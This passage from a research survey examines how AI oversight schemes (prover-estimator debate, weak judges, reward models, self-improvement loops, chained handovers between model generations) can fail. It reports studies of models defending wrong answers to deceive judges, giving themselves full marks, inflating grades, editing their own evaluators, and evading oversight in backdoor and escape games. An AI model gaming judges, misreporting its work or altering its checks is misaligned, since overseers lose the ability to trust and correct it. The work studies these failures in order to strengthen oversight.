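whatever the estimator does. With ρ = 4 and d = 3, this is 1/256.

The guarantee works because the stakes grow by a factor of ρ at each level. In this example, the opening reward is 1/256, the stakes in the three rounds of splitting are 1/64, 1/16 and 1/4, and the stake on the human's answer is 1. Suppose the estimator gives a true claim a probability of zero, which denies the prover the opening reward. To stay consistent, the estimator must be wrong by at least 1/4 about some part, then by 1/16 about a part of that, and then by 1/64 about the question the human answers. If its estimates become accurate sooner, the prover gains from the inconsistency. The error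 times the stake is at least 1/64 at every level, so the estimator loses more than the 1/256 it saved.

A dishonest prover can do little better than its accuracy allows. For any strategy it uses, there is an estimator that limits its average payoff to

(share of answers that are correct)/ρ^(d+1) + η,

where η is a margin that the estimator can shrink by using more computation. This holds even if the argument is unstable or obfuscated. A prover that is right 90 percent of the time would therefore earn at most 0.9/256 plus the margin, less than an honest one if η is below 0.0004.

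Reaching that precision may take a lot of computation. The bound on the estimator's computation grows with 1/η², so making the margin η ten times smaller raises the bound a hundredfold. The bound also grows with 2^(3q), where q is the number of parts. This factor is about a billion for ten parts, so each question should split into only a few. The proof shows that a suitable estimator exists, but training would still have to find it, because the procedure that constructs it in the proof needs the true answers and so can't be run in practice.

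The protocol also rejects correct but delicate arguments. If a true claim needs ten parts at each of three levels, the estimator can deny it with errors of only 1/10, 1/100 and 1/1,000. With the stakes set for ρ = 4, the estimator loses 1/1,000 by lying but avoids a loss of 1/256, so the honest prover receives less than its guaranteed payoff. Setting the stakes for ρ = 10 would protect the argument but reduce the guaranteed payoff to 1/10,000.

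The million-step computation has the same problem. A true claim that splits into two necessary halves has ρ = 2, so with 20 levels the guaranteed payoff is only about one in two million. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest requiring computer-checkable proofs for such precise arguments and using their protocol for questions that depend on a lot of imperfect evidence. They think it is reasonable to distrust an argument that depends on exact combinations of imprecise judgments.

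### Correlated evidence in safety assessments

The theorem also assumes that the human's answers at the leaves are correct. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that people cannot reliably judge many of the questions in AI safety research, even after splitting them up. Their main example is an overall safety assessment, which combines many pieces of research to estimate the probability that a new AI system is not scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden objective).

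One part of such an assessment might ask how relevant an experiment on a deliberately misaligned model is to the new system. Bowkis and colleagues call this a fuzzy judgment, because it has no clear criteria and experts may disagree. People may also be systematically wrong about it. Splitting the assessment would still help if its parts were easier to judge than the whole, but Bowkis and colleagues consider it an open question how often this is true.

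The errors may also be worse than random. An AI researcher trained on human approval learns to avoid mistakes that reviewers notice, so the remaining ones tend to be those reviewers miss. Bowkis and colleagues expect the AI's undetected mistakes to be harder to spot than people's. In many sciences, later experiments eventually expose such mistakes, but an overly optimistic safety assessment could lead to the release of a dangerous system before anyone finds the error.

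Even if every part is correct, the parts may share the same uncertainty. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence against scheming but all depend on one theory of how AI systems behave. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of scheming is 20 percent before anyone reads the papers, and each paper halves the odds. If the papers are independent, the chance falls to about 0.024 percent. But if there is still a 10 percent chance that the theory is wrong and the papers provide no evidence, the chance of scheming is about 2 percent, or about 80 times as high. More papers based on the same theory would hardly reduce it.

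Correlated errors made the chain of judgments unreliable, and a safety assessment has more sources of correlation. AIs doing the research may share weights and training data, human reviewers may share biases, and papers may share methods. Papers can also depend on one another as a group even if no two of them are correlated. The correlations can change suddenly. If a new system learned to manipulate its own training, every paper that had ruled this out would fail at once.

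Bowkis and colleagues argue that existing oversight protocols do not recombine such evidence well. Debate, for example, usually splits a claim into parts that together logically imply it. The parts of a safety assessment are probabilities related in complicated ways, so knowing each one is not enough to calculate the total.

Prover-estimator debate partly answers this objection. The estimator gives probabilities for combinations of answers, so it can show that several parts would probably fail together, and ρ limits the damage however the parts are correlated. But the protocol still relies on the prover's split including everything that matters. The human can examine the ten papers' shared theory if it appears as a separate part, and adding one necessary assumption to a majority with two-thirds support raises ρ only from 4 to 5. If nobody has noticed the assumption, however, the human has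 no such part to examine.

An overseer could instead rely on a few key papers. The correlations among them would be simpler, but the overseer would have to trust whoever chose them. Bowkis and colleagues suggest training an AI system to condense a large body of research into a few new papers. Its score would depend on how well another system could predict the original conclusions from the new papers. They also propose testing oversight methods on questions that experts can judge but the overseers cannot, so that researchers can measure the errors.

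### People judging a model that is usually right

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) ran such a test in *Confirmation bias* with 192 people who lacked specialist knowledge. Each person answered four two-option questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They could question GPT-3.5, which they knew was right most of the time. It had answered three of each person's four questions correctly when the researchers asked it directly beforehand.

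Participants were right 55 percent of the time on their own and 71 percent after questioning the model. They would have scored 75 percent by accepting the model's original answers. A bonus for good questioning made no significant difference.

Half the participants first read arguments from the model for both answers, as in a short debate. They scored 73 percent, compared with 69 percent for the others, but the overall benefit was not statistically significant. They did do better on questions the model had got wrong, and they deferred to it less. On average, their odds that the model's answer was right rose by a factor of 2.9, compared with 5 for the others.

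In 72 conversations, a participant reached the right answer even though the model's original answer was wrong. In 40 of these, the participant had gotten the model to contradict itself, pieced the answer together from several questions, or both. Checking consistency can therefore help people find errors. But in a second study, Recchia and colleagues found that online research made people more confident in the model's answers even when those answers were wrong. If people who judge the leaves of a tree tend to believe the model, they will make the same kind of error at every leaf, and adding leaves will not average the error out.

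### AI critics and weaker judges

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tested whether debate helps a weaker AI judge decide which answers deserve a reward in training. A stronger model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle and argued for it. In the debates, a critic also said whether it agreed and why. The judge saw the whole problem and solution and marked the solution right or wrong. The researchers then compared its verdicts with the known results.

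The table shows how much adding the critic improved the judge's macro-F1, a score out of 100 that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. The last two columns show how often the judge had worked through the problem itself when it gave a correct verdict.

| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Gain from critic | Judge checked, no critic | Judge checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
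| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The critic helped in three of the five pairings. In those three, it was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better at this than the judge, and the judge often just summarised the critic's opinion. Five pairings are too few to show which condition matters more. With a simpler prompt, the gain for the larger Qwen pairing fell to 7.3 points.

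In the three successful pairings, the judge approved wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often. Almost all the benefit came from the critic's first statement. Letting the two sides reply to each other left the verdict unchanged in 94 to 99 percent of cases. This suggests one independent criticism is enough for labelling answers, though the experiment did not include training models on the labels.

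A judge also has to resist deliberate deception. In simulations for *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 defended a wrong answer to each of 198 graduate-level science questions, and the judge, the smaller Haiku 4.5, could challenge each answer up to 12 times. Haiku accepted 6 percent of the wrong answers. It accepted 9 percent when the researchers told Sonnet that the judge was a smaller model and instructed Sonnet to keep up a convincing defence, but the increase could be due to chance.

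Haiku did much worse on harder questions, even without deliberate deception. On 513 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge in many fields, it accepted 32 percent of Sonnet's wrong first answers without revision and only 25 percent of the right ones. A stronger pair did better on the same questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted 37 percent of GPT-5.5's wrong first answers and 73 percent of its right ones.

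### Searching for errors before expert review

Splitting an answer can also help an overseer decide what to read. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) considers experts who receive far more AI-written proofs, most of them wrong, than they can check. An automatic filter should remove as many wrong proofs as possible while losing very few correct ones.

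Their system splits a proof into two parts and usually splits each part once more. A model looks for errors in the whole proof and in every part. The system then checks each suspected error 16 times, judging each time whether it is real and serious enough to invalidate the proof. If enough of the 16 judgments confirm any one error, the system rejects the proof.

This rule has the weakness of any argument in which every part must pass, since each suspected error is another chance to reject a correct proof. The second step is meant to remove these false alarms. Judging a specific error is also easier than judging a whole proof. On research-level problems, gpt-oss-120b scored 0.68 at telling right from wrong for whole proofs and 0.90 for specific errors, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

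The table shows the share of wrong proofs that the filter removed while losing at most 5 percent of correct ones, with gpt-oss-120b as the model. The comparison method judges each whole proof 16 times and counts the votes.

| Problems | Voting on whole proofs | Searching in parts | After training the second step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam100 (competition) | 38% | 70% | 90% |
| Hard2Verify (competition) | 69% | 85% | 83% |
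| FirstProof-Eval (research) | 36% | 58% | 62% |

If one proof in 100 is correct, the Putnam figures mean that experts would read about 65 proofs for each correct one after voting, 32 after the search in parts, and 12 after training. These results are somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose the rejection threshold using the same proofs they used to measure performance. On the research problems, the search in parts also did better than voting at every compute budget they compared, so its advantage does not come only from using more computation.

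Unlike in Ought's experiment, the model always sees the complete problem and proof, even when it is looking for errors in one part. Nie and colleagues did this because judging a part without its context can produce false alarms. This would not be possible if the problem and proof were too long for the model to read.

They also used the system with stronger models to review 11 mathematical papers from OpenAI, each claiming to solve a central problem in its field. The system found mistakes in all 11, and human experts confirmed them. The main conclusions still held after the mistakes were corrected.

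## Long chains of approved steps

Some work is too long to judge as a whole but can be judged one change at a time. Suppose the foundation asks an AI system to improve its grant-making plan over ten rounds. In each round the system offers four revisions, and the reviewer adopts the one that looks best compared with the current plan. By the tenth round the plan has changed too much for the reviewer to compare it with the original, so the only evidence that it has improved is that the reviewer approved each of the ten steps.

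The reviewer's errors help decide which revisions enter the chain, so overestimates and underestimates don't cancel. Normally they would partly cancel, and noise would grow with the square root of the chain's length.

### How selection gives errors the same sign

Suppose every revision is exactly as good as the plan it would replace, and the reviewer's errors on the log scale are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of σ = 0.5. The reviewer then adopts whichever of the four revisions got the highest error. The highest of four normal draws is on average 1.03 standard deviations above the mean, so the adopted revision looks better by 1.03 × 0.5 = 0.515 on the log scale, or a factor of 1.67. After ten rounds these errors add up to 5.15, so the plan appears to be about 170 times better when it has not improved at all.

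With n steps and k options per step, the expected log error is

nσm_k,

where m_k is the average highest value among k draws from a standard normal distribution. This grows in proportion to n, as a bias does, even though no single judgment is biased. Noise only blurs the result, and about two-thirds of such chains would show a gain between 57-fold and 520-fold. If the reviewer could compare the first and last plans directly, that one judgment would have a spread of only 0.5, or a factor of 1.65 either way.

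| Options per step | False gain after one step | False gain after ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no choice) | none | none |
| 2 | 1.33-fold | 17-fold |
| 4 | 1.67-fold | 170-fold |
| 8 | 2.04-fold | 1,200-fold |
| 16 | 2.42-fold | 6,800-fold |

Approving or rejecting proposals one at a time is also a form of selection. If every revision is exactly as good as the current plan and the reviewer adopts those that look better, about half will pass, with an average log error of 0.8σ. After ten approvals, the plan would appear to have improved 54-fold without having improved at all.

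The plan can even get worse. If every revision is 10 percent worse than the plan it replaces, ten rounds leave the plan with 35 percent of its original value, while the chained comparisons indicate a 60-fold gain. Selection error can cause this without anyone intending it, whereas the chair in McKelvey's theorem had to choose proposals cleverly to lead voters astray.

### One test reused for every version

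The false gain grows much more slowly if a fixed test scores every version. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) analyses a "null loop", in which an AI system repeatedly proposes changes to itself and none of them helps. The system keeps a change if the changed version scores higher than the current one on the same set of test tasks. With 99 proposals, it would accept an average of 4.2 and report a gain of 2.5 standard deviations of the test's error.

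In this case, the error belongs to the version being tested, not to the comparison. When a version replaces another, its lucky score becomes the standard the next one has to beat, so the errors of the intermediate versions cancel and only the total number of proposals matters. With σ = 0.5, forty proposals would give a false gain of about threefold, whether they came in one round or ten. Comparing the first and last versions on the same test would repeat this error, so new test tasks are needed to expose it.

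Chen and colleagues treat the null loop only as a reference point, because real errors on shared tasks are correlated. Later proposals may also depend on earlier scores, since an AI system that sees which changes raised its score can adapt to the quirks of those tasks. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) shows that standard statistical corrections don't allow for this.

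### What happens when a model optimizes against a judge

Real options differ in quality, so choosing the best-looking one usually brings some improvement. AI developers rely on this when they train a reward model on comparisons to score answers, then use it to select or reinforce a language model's answers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how far this improvement can go. A large "gold" reward model replaced human judges. Smaller reward models learned from its comparisons, then chose the answer they scored highest out of n.

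As n grew, the small model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and then fell. If d measures how far selection has moved the answers from the original model's, the gold score closely followed

R(d) = d(α − βd),

where α and β depend on the reward model. The formula has its peak at d = α/2β, and at twice that distance all the gains are gone. Gao and colleagues fitted it to results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted what happened with up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning gave a similar pattern, with a slightly different formula.

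They distinguish two causes. The first is selection on noise. If true quality and the judge's error both follow bell curves and are independent, the share of the apparent gain that is real is

variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error).

If the reviewer's four revisions differ in true log value with a spread of 0.5, as large as the spread of the errors, half of the apparent log gain is real. After ten rounds the plan would typically look 1,450 times better but be 38 times better. Noise of this kind exaggerates progress but doesn't reverse it, so it cannot explain why the gold score fell. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to the second cause, that strong selection finds answers unlike any the judge learned from. For example, a judge trained on answers where longer was better may keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping.

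Collecting fresh comparisons as the answers change should help with this second cause. Under the paper's formula for reinforcement learning, splitting the same total distance into k rounds, each with a newly trained judge, adds βd log k to the final gold score if α and β stay the same in every round. Fresh comparisons don't address selection on noise.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and judges built on newer Qwen3 models, varying the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000. They prove that the achievable gain grows roughly as

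√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted amount of optimization, which for choosing the best of n answers is about log n − 1. The measured peaks fitted √log M closely, even when noise had changed a third of the comparisons.

Because the achievable gain depends on the logarithm of the number of comparisons, adding comparisons raises it slowly. Under this formula, doubling the gain requires raising the number of comparisons to the fourth power, so a developer who started with 600 would need about 130 billion. The formula also suggests that the number of answers a judge can usefully choose among grows at most roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons it learned from. Choosing among more answers than that mostly selects for the judge's errors. Removing the separate judge doesn't avoid the problem, since *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization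 in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds the same rise and fall in methods that train a model directly on preferences.

Accepting any one of many attempts can also hide a decline in quality. *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* (Fetanat, 2026) repeated an evaluation in which an AI judge read programs without running them. In the repeat, 67 percent of one trained model's programs were not valid Python, up from 0.4 percent, but the judge's chance of approving at least one of 32 attempts at a problem fell only from 96.7 to 94.0 percent. With one attempt per problem, the judge placed this model 16 percentage points below the untrained original. With 128 attempts, the gap was 0.7 points by the judge's scores but still 16 points when the programs were run. Fetanat could not find the cause of the invalid code and does not blame training against a judge. A second model, trained on the results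 of running its programs, had the same fault.

### Systems that judge their own work

A model that supplies its own training signal is both worker and overseer in a chain of approved steps. In the simplest case, its reward is the grade it gives itself. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) shows that in this case, giving itself full marks always earns the model more than grading honestly, however bad the answer is. The paper also reports grade inflation in its experiments.

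Usually a model's judgment of its own answers affects training less directly, for example by deciding which answers it learns from. Chen and colleagues describe a study in which a model's own judge accepted more and more of the model's answers while accuracy on a hidden test stayed flat. In a robotics study, the system's changes kept passing its tests, but the robot never completed the task. If a system can also change its own judge, its score may rise only because the judge has become more lenient.

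Some results are positive. *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations* (2025) trained a judge of images and text on data it had generated and filtered itself. Over four rounds, the share of data that passed the filter rose from 19 to 43 percent. The judge also improved on outside benchmarks, by an average of 10 percent in the first round and 3 percent in each later one. These gains are better evidence of improvement, because the filter can accept more data without the judge getting better. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) offers theoretical guarantees for a loop in which a model's reward for an answer is the log of the probability it already assigns to that answer. Such a loop strengthens the model's existing tendencies, so it should help where likely answers tend to be good ones. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, calls it an open question whether training a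 verifier on its own output escapes the circularity or only moves it elsewhere.

Many studies do not report enough to settle the matter. Chen and colleagues examined 90 studies that describe their systems as recursively self-improving. By their coding, 60 percent tested the result on tasks not used in selection, but in a random sample coded by people, only 45 percent did. Only 22 percent ran the whole loop at least twice and tested each outcome independently. Fourteen of the systems changed their own evaluators, tests or grading criteria, and eight of those had no fixed outside reference.

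### Passing oversight to the next generation

Some plans for overseeing very capable AI deliberately form a chain of this kind. People check a first AI system, which then helps to check a slightly stronger one, and so on. Bowkis and colleagues point out that each safety assessment has to show both that the next system isn't scheming and that people will be able to assess its research well enough to rely on that research for the following assessment. If AI systems design the measures of safety, a flaw in one measure carries over into all later work that relies on it.

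In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to quantify such a plan. They had language models of different ability play four games, each between an overseer and an opponent trying to defeat oversight. They then fitted lines relating skill in each role to general ability, measured by Elo ratings based on human votes. A 400-point Elo advantage means odds of 10 to 1. The table shows their estimates for overseeing an opponent 400 points stronger, using the best number of intermediate steps.

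| Game | What the overseer must do | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | As a group of villagers, identify the hidden Mafia player | 13.5% |
| Debate | Choose the correct side after hearing two debaters | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice a hidden flaw that the opponent put into a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated company | 9.4% |

A judge guessing at random would be right in half of the debates, so even the best result is barely better than guessing. The estimates are also extrapolations, because the tested models, all from early 2025 or before, had ratings only 274 points apart.

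To find the best number of steps, Engels and colleagues divide the total gap Δ into n equal parts and assume that oversight must succeed at every step. Let A be the overseer's advantage in the game against an opponent of equal general ability. If general ability helps both roles equally, the overall chance of success is

[1 + 10^((Δ/n − A)/400)]^(−n).

Smaller steps make each contest easier, but the overseer has to win more of them. For example, with Δ = 1,000 and A = 400:

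| Steps | Chance of success at each step | Chance of success at every step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 3% |
| 2 | 36% | 13% |
| 5 | 76% | 25% |
| 10 | 85% | 19% |

Five steps are best here. As the overseer's advantage grows, the best number of steps for a gap of Δ points approaches Δ × ln(10)/400, which is 5.8 when the gap is 1,000 points. If the overseer has no advantage against an equal, every step has less than a 50% chance of success, and a single step is best.

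Multiplying the chances of success at each step assumes that the steps are independent. Engels and colleagues measured only single steps, and they acknowledge that dependence between steps could make errors compound or shrink. If each of five steps has a 76 percent chance of success, the overall success rate is 76 percent when failures always happen together, but it can fall as low as 0 when they happen in different runs. A weakness that one overseer misses may also make its successor a worse overseer, which would lower the chance of success at later steps.

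The calculation also leaves out selection. Suppose developers respond to each failed inspection by retraining the model in a way that hides the problem without fixing it. If the overseer catches an unsafe model 76 percent of the time and the developers try four times, the chance that a version gets through is 1 − 0.76⁴, or 67 percent, assuming the inspections are independent. Over five generations, the chance of catching every unsafe version would fall from 25 percent with one try per generation to 0.4 percent with four.

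### What each remedy corrects

The table shows several ways the reviewer could estimate the total gain over the ten rounds, and how far off each estimate would be if no revision made any real difference. It covers noise with σ = 0.5 and a bias of b = 0.1 in favour of the newer plan in every comparison. A "fresh" judgment is one the reviewer makes after adopting a revision, and it doesn't affect which revisions are adopted.

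| Basis of the estimate | Typical factor from noise | Factor from bias | Factor from selection | Needs distant comparisons? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The ten judgments used to choose | 3.0 | 2.7 | 170 | No |
| The same, averaging four independent overseers | 1.7 | 2.7 if they share the bias | 13 | No |
| Only five rounds instead of ten | 2.2 | 1.65 | 13 | No |
| A fresh judgment of each adopted step | 4.9 | 2.7 | 1 | No |
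| Fresh judgments of plans two steps apart | 3.1 | 1.65 | 1 | Slightly |
| One fresh comparison of first and last | 1.65 | 1.1 | 1 | Yes |

Comparing every revision with the original plan, as in the star design, stops errors from accumulating and keeps the standard from drifting. The reviewer still chooses among four options, but only the last choice inflates the final estimate, by a factor of 1.67, and a fresh comparison at the end removes that inflation. However, the reviewer must then make the very comparison they find too hard, and it becomes harder as the plan changes.

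**Random long-range audits.** Comparing two plans from different rounds closes a loop, as in the ring design, and exposes any disagreement with the chain. In the ten-round example, a single audit of the first and last plans would show a discrepancy of 4.2 standard deviations, while ten audits of neighbouring plans would together show only 2.7. Long-range audits also cover more of the chain. A randomly chosen pair of the 11 plans spans the fifth change 55 percent of the time, while a randomly chosen neighbouring pair does so only 10 percent of the time. The pairs should be chosen at random after the system has submitted its work, so that it cannot prepare for the audit. But if the final plan is written so persuasively that it misleads the reviewer in every comparison, the audit will agree with the chain, because no loop reveals errors that belong to an item.

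The reviewer can remove selection error without comparing distant plans by judging each adopted revision again. The first judgment was high partly by luck, and there is no reason to expect the same luck in the second. The ten new judgments still have a typical error of a factor of 4.9, but making each one four times and averaging the results would reduce this to 2.2. To keep selection error out, the new judgments must not influence which plans are kept. Chen and colleagues make the same point about developers who use their final benchmark to decide which version of a model to keep.

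A simple check on each version alone, with no comparison, can also work. Fetanat recommends reporting how many programs are valid Python alongside the judge's score. This would have exposed the damaged models at once, although valid code can still be wrong.

Sun and colleagues show how developers can reuse one set of test tasks safely. Their method, REUSE, hides the scores from the system that proposes changes and reveals only whether a change was accepted. It also requires stronger evidence as the number of possible sequences of past decisions grows. With four options per round and a 5 percent overall risk of any false approval, each comparison in the first round is allowed an error chance of 1 in 320. By the tenth round, if every earlier round led to a change, the allowed chance is about 1 in 250 billion. Even then, an improvement needs to be only about twice as large as in the first round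 to be detected, if the two versions differ on the same share of tasks.

In a test of REUSE, a language model spent 200 rounds trying to improve a program for classifying land cover. Under other methods, up to 20.7 percent of the accepted changes were not real improvements. With REUSE, every accepted change was a real improvement, and the final program was within 0.04 percentage points of the best alternatives. REUSE's guarantee protects against errors from noise and selection, but only for what the test measures, so it will still certify changes that improve the wrong thing if the test rewards them.

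**Independent overseers.** Averaging the judgments of four independent overseers halves the noise, which reduces the false gain from 170-fold to 13-fold. It is better to have a second overseer measure the steps that the first one chose. If their errors are unrelated, no false gain remains. If their errors have a correlation of 0.39, the average that Kohli found among nine AI judges, a false gain of about 7-fold remains, because the second overseer shares some of the errors that got a revision chosen. In the study where a model's judge accepted more and more wrong answers, judges from other model families accepted them too. Adding a critic that is no better than the judge may not help, as *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* found in two of its five pairings.

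Limiting a chain to five rounds instead of ten reduces the false gain from 170-fold to 13-fold. Choosing between two options instead of four over ten rounds reduces it to 17-fold. Both limits also reduce real improvement, so they suit cases where the judge's errors are large compared with the differences between options. A limit on length helps most if work can continue only after a new kind of check, because two five-step chains joined without one produce the same error as a ten-step chain. Engels and colleagues describe the risk of passing oversight between generations of AI as a half-life. If each handover succeeds 90 percent of the time and any failure is permanent, the chance of still being in control falls to one half after 6.6 handovers.

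An overseer who cannot compare distant versions can still use fresh judgments, independent overseers, tests of single versions and shorter chains. Together these can remove selection error and reduce noise, but they leave any bias that all the available judges share at every step. Over 100 steps, a shared bias of 0.1 per step inflates the apparent gain by a factor of 22,000, and no number of fresh judgments of neighbouring versions would reduce it. Comparing versions slightly further apart makes a large difference. Chen found that comparisons spanning about the square root of a row's length were enough to control noise between its ends. If the overseer could compare versions ten steps apart, with the bias in each comparison still 0.1, the bias would accumulate over ten comparisons instead of 100, and the inflation would fall to a factor of 2.7.
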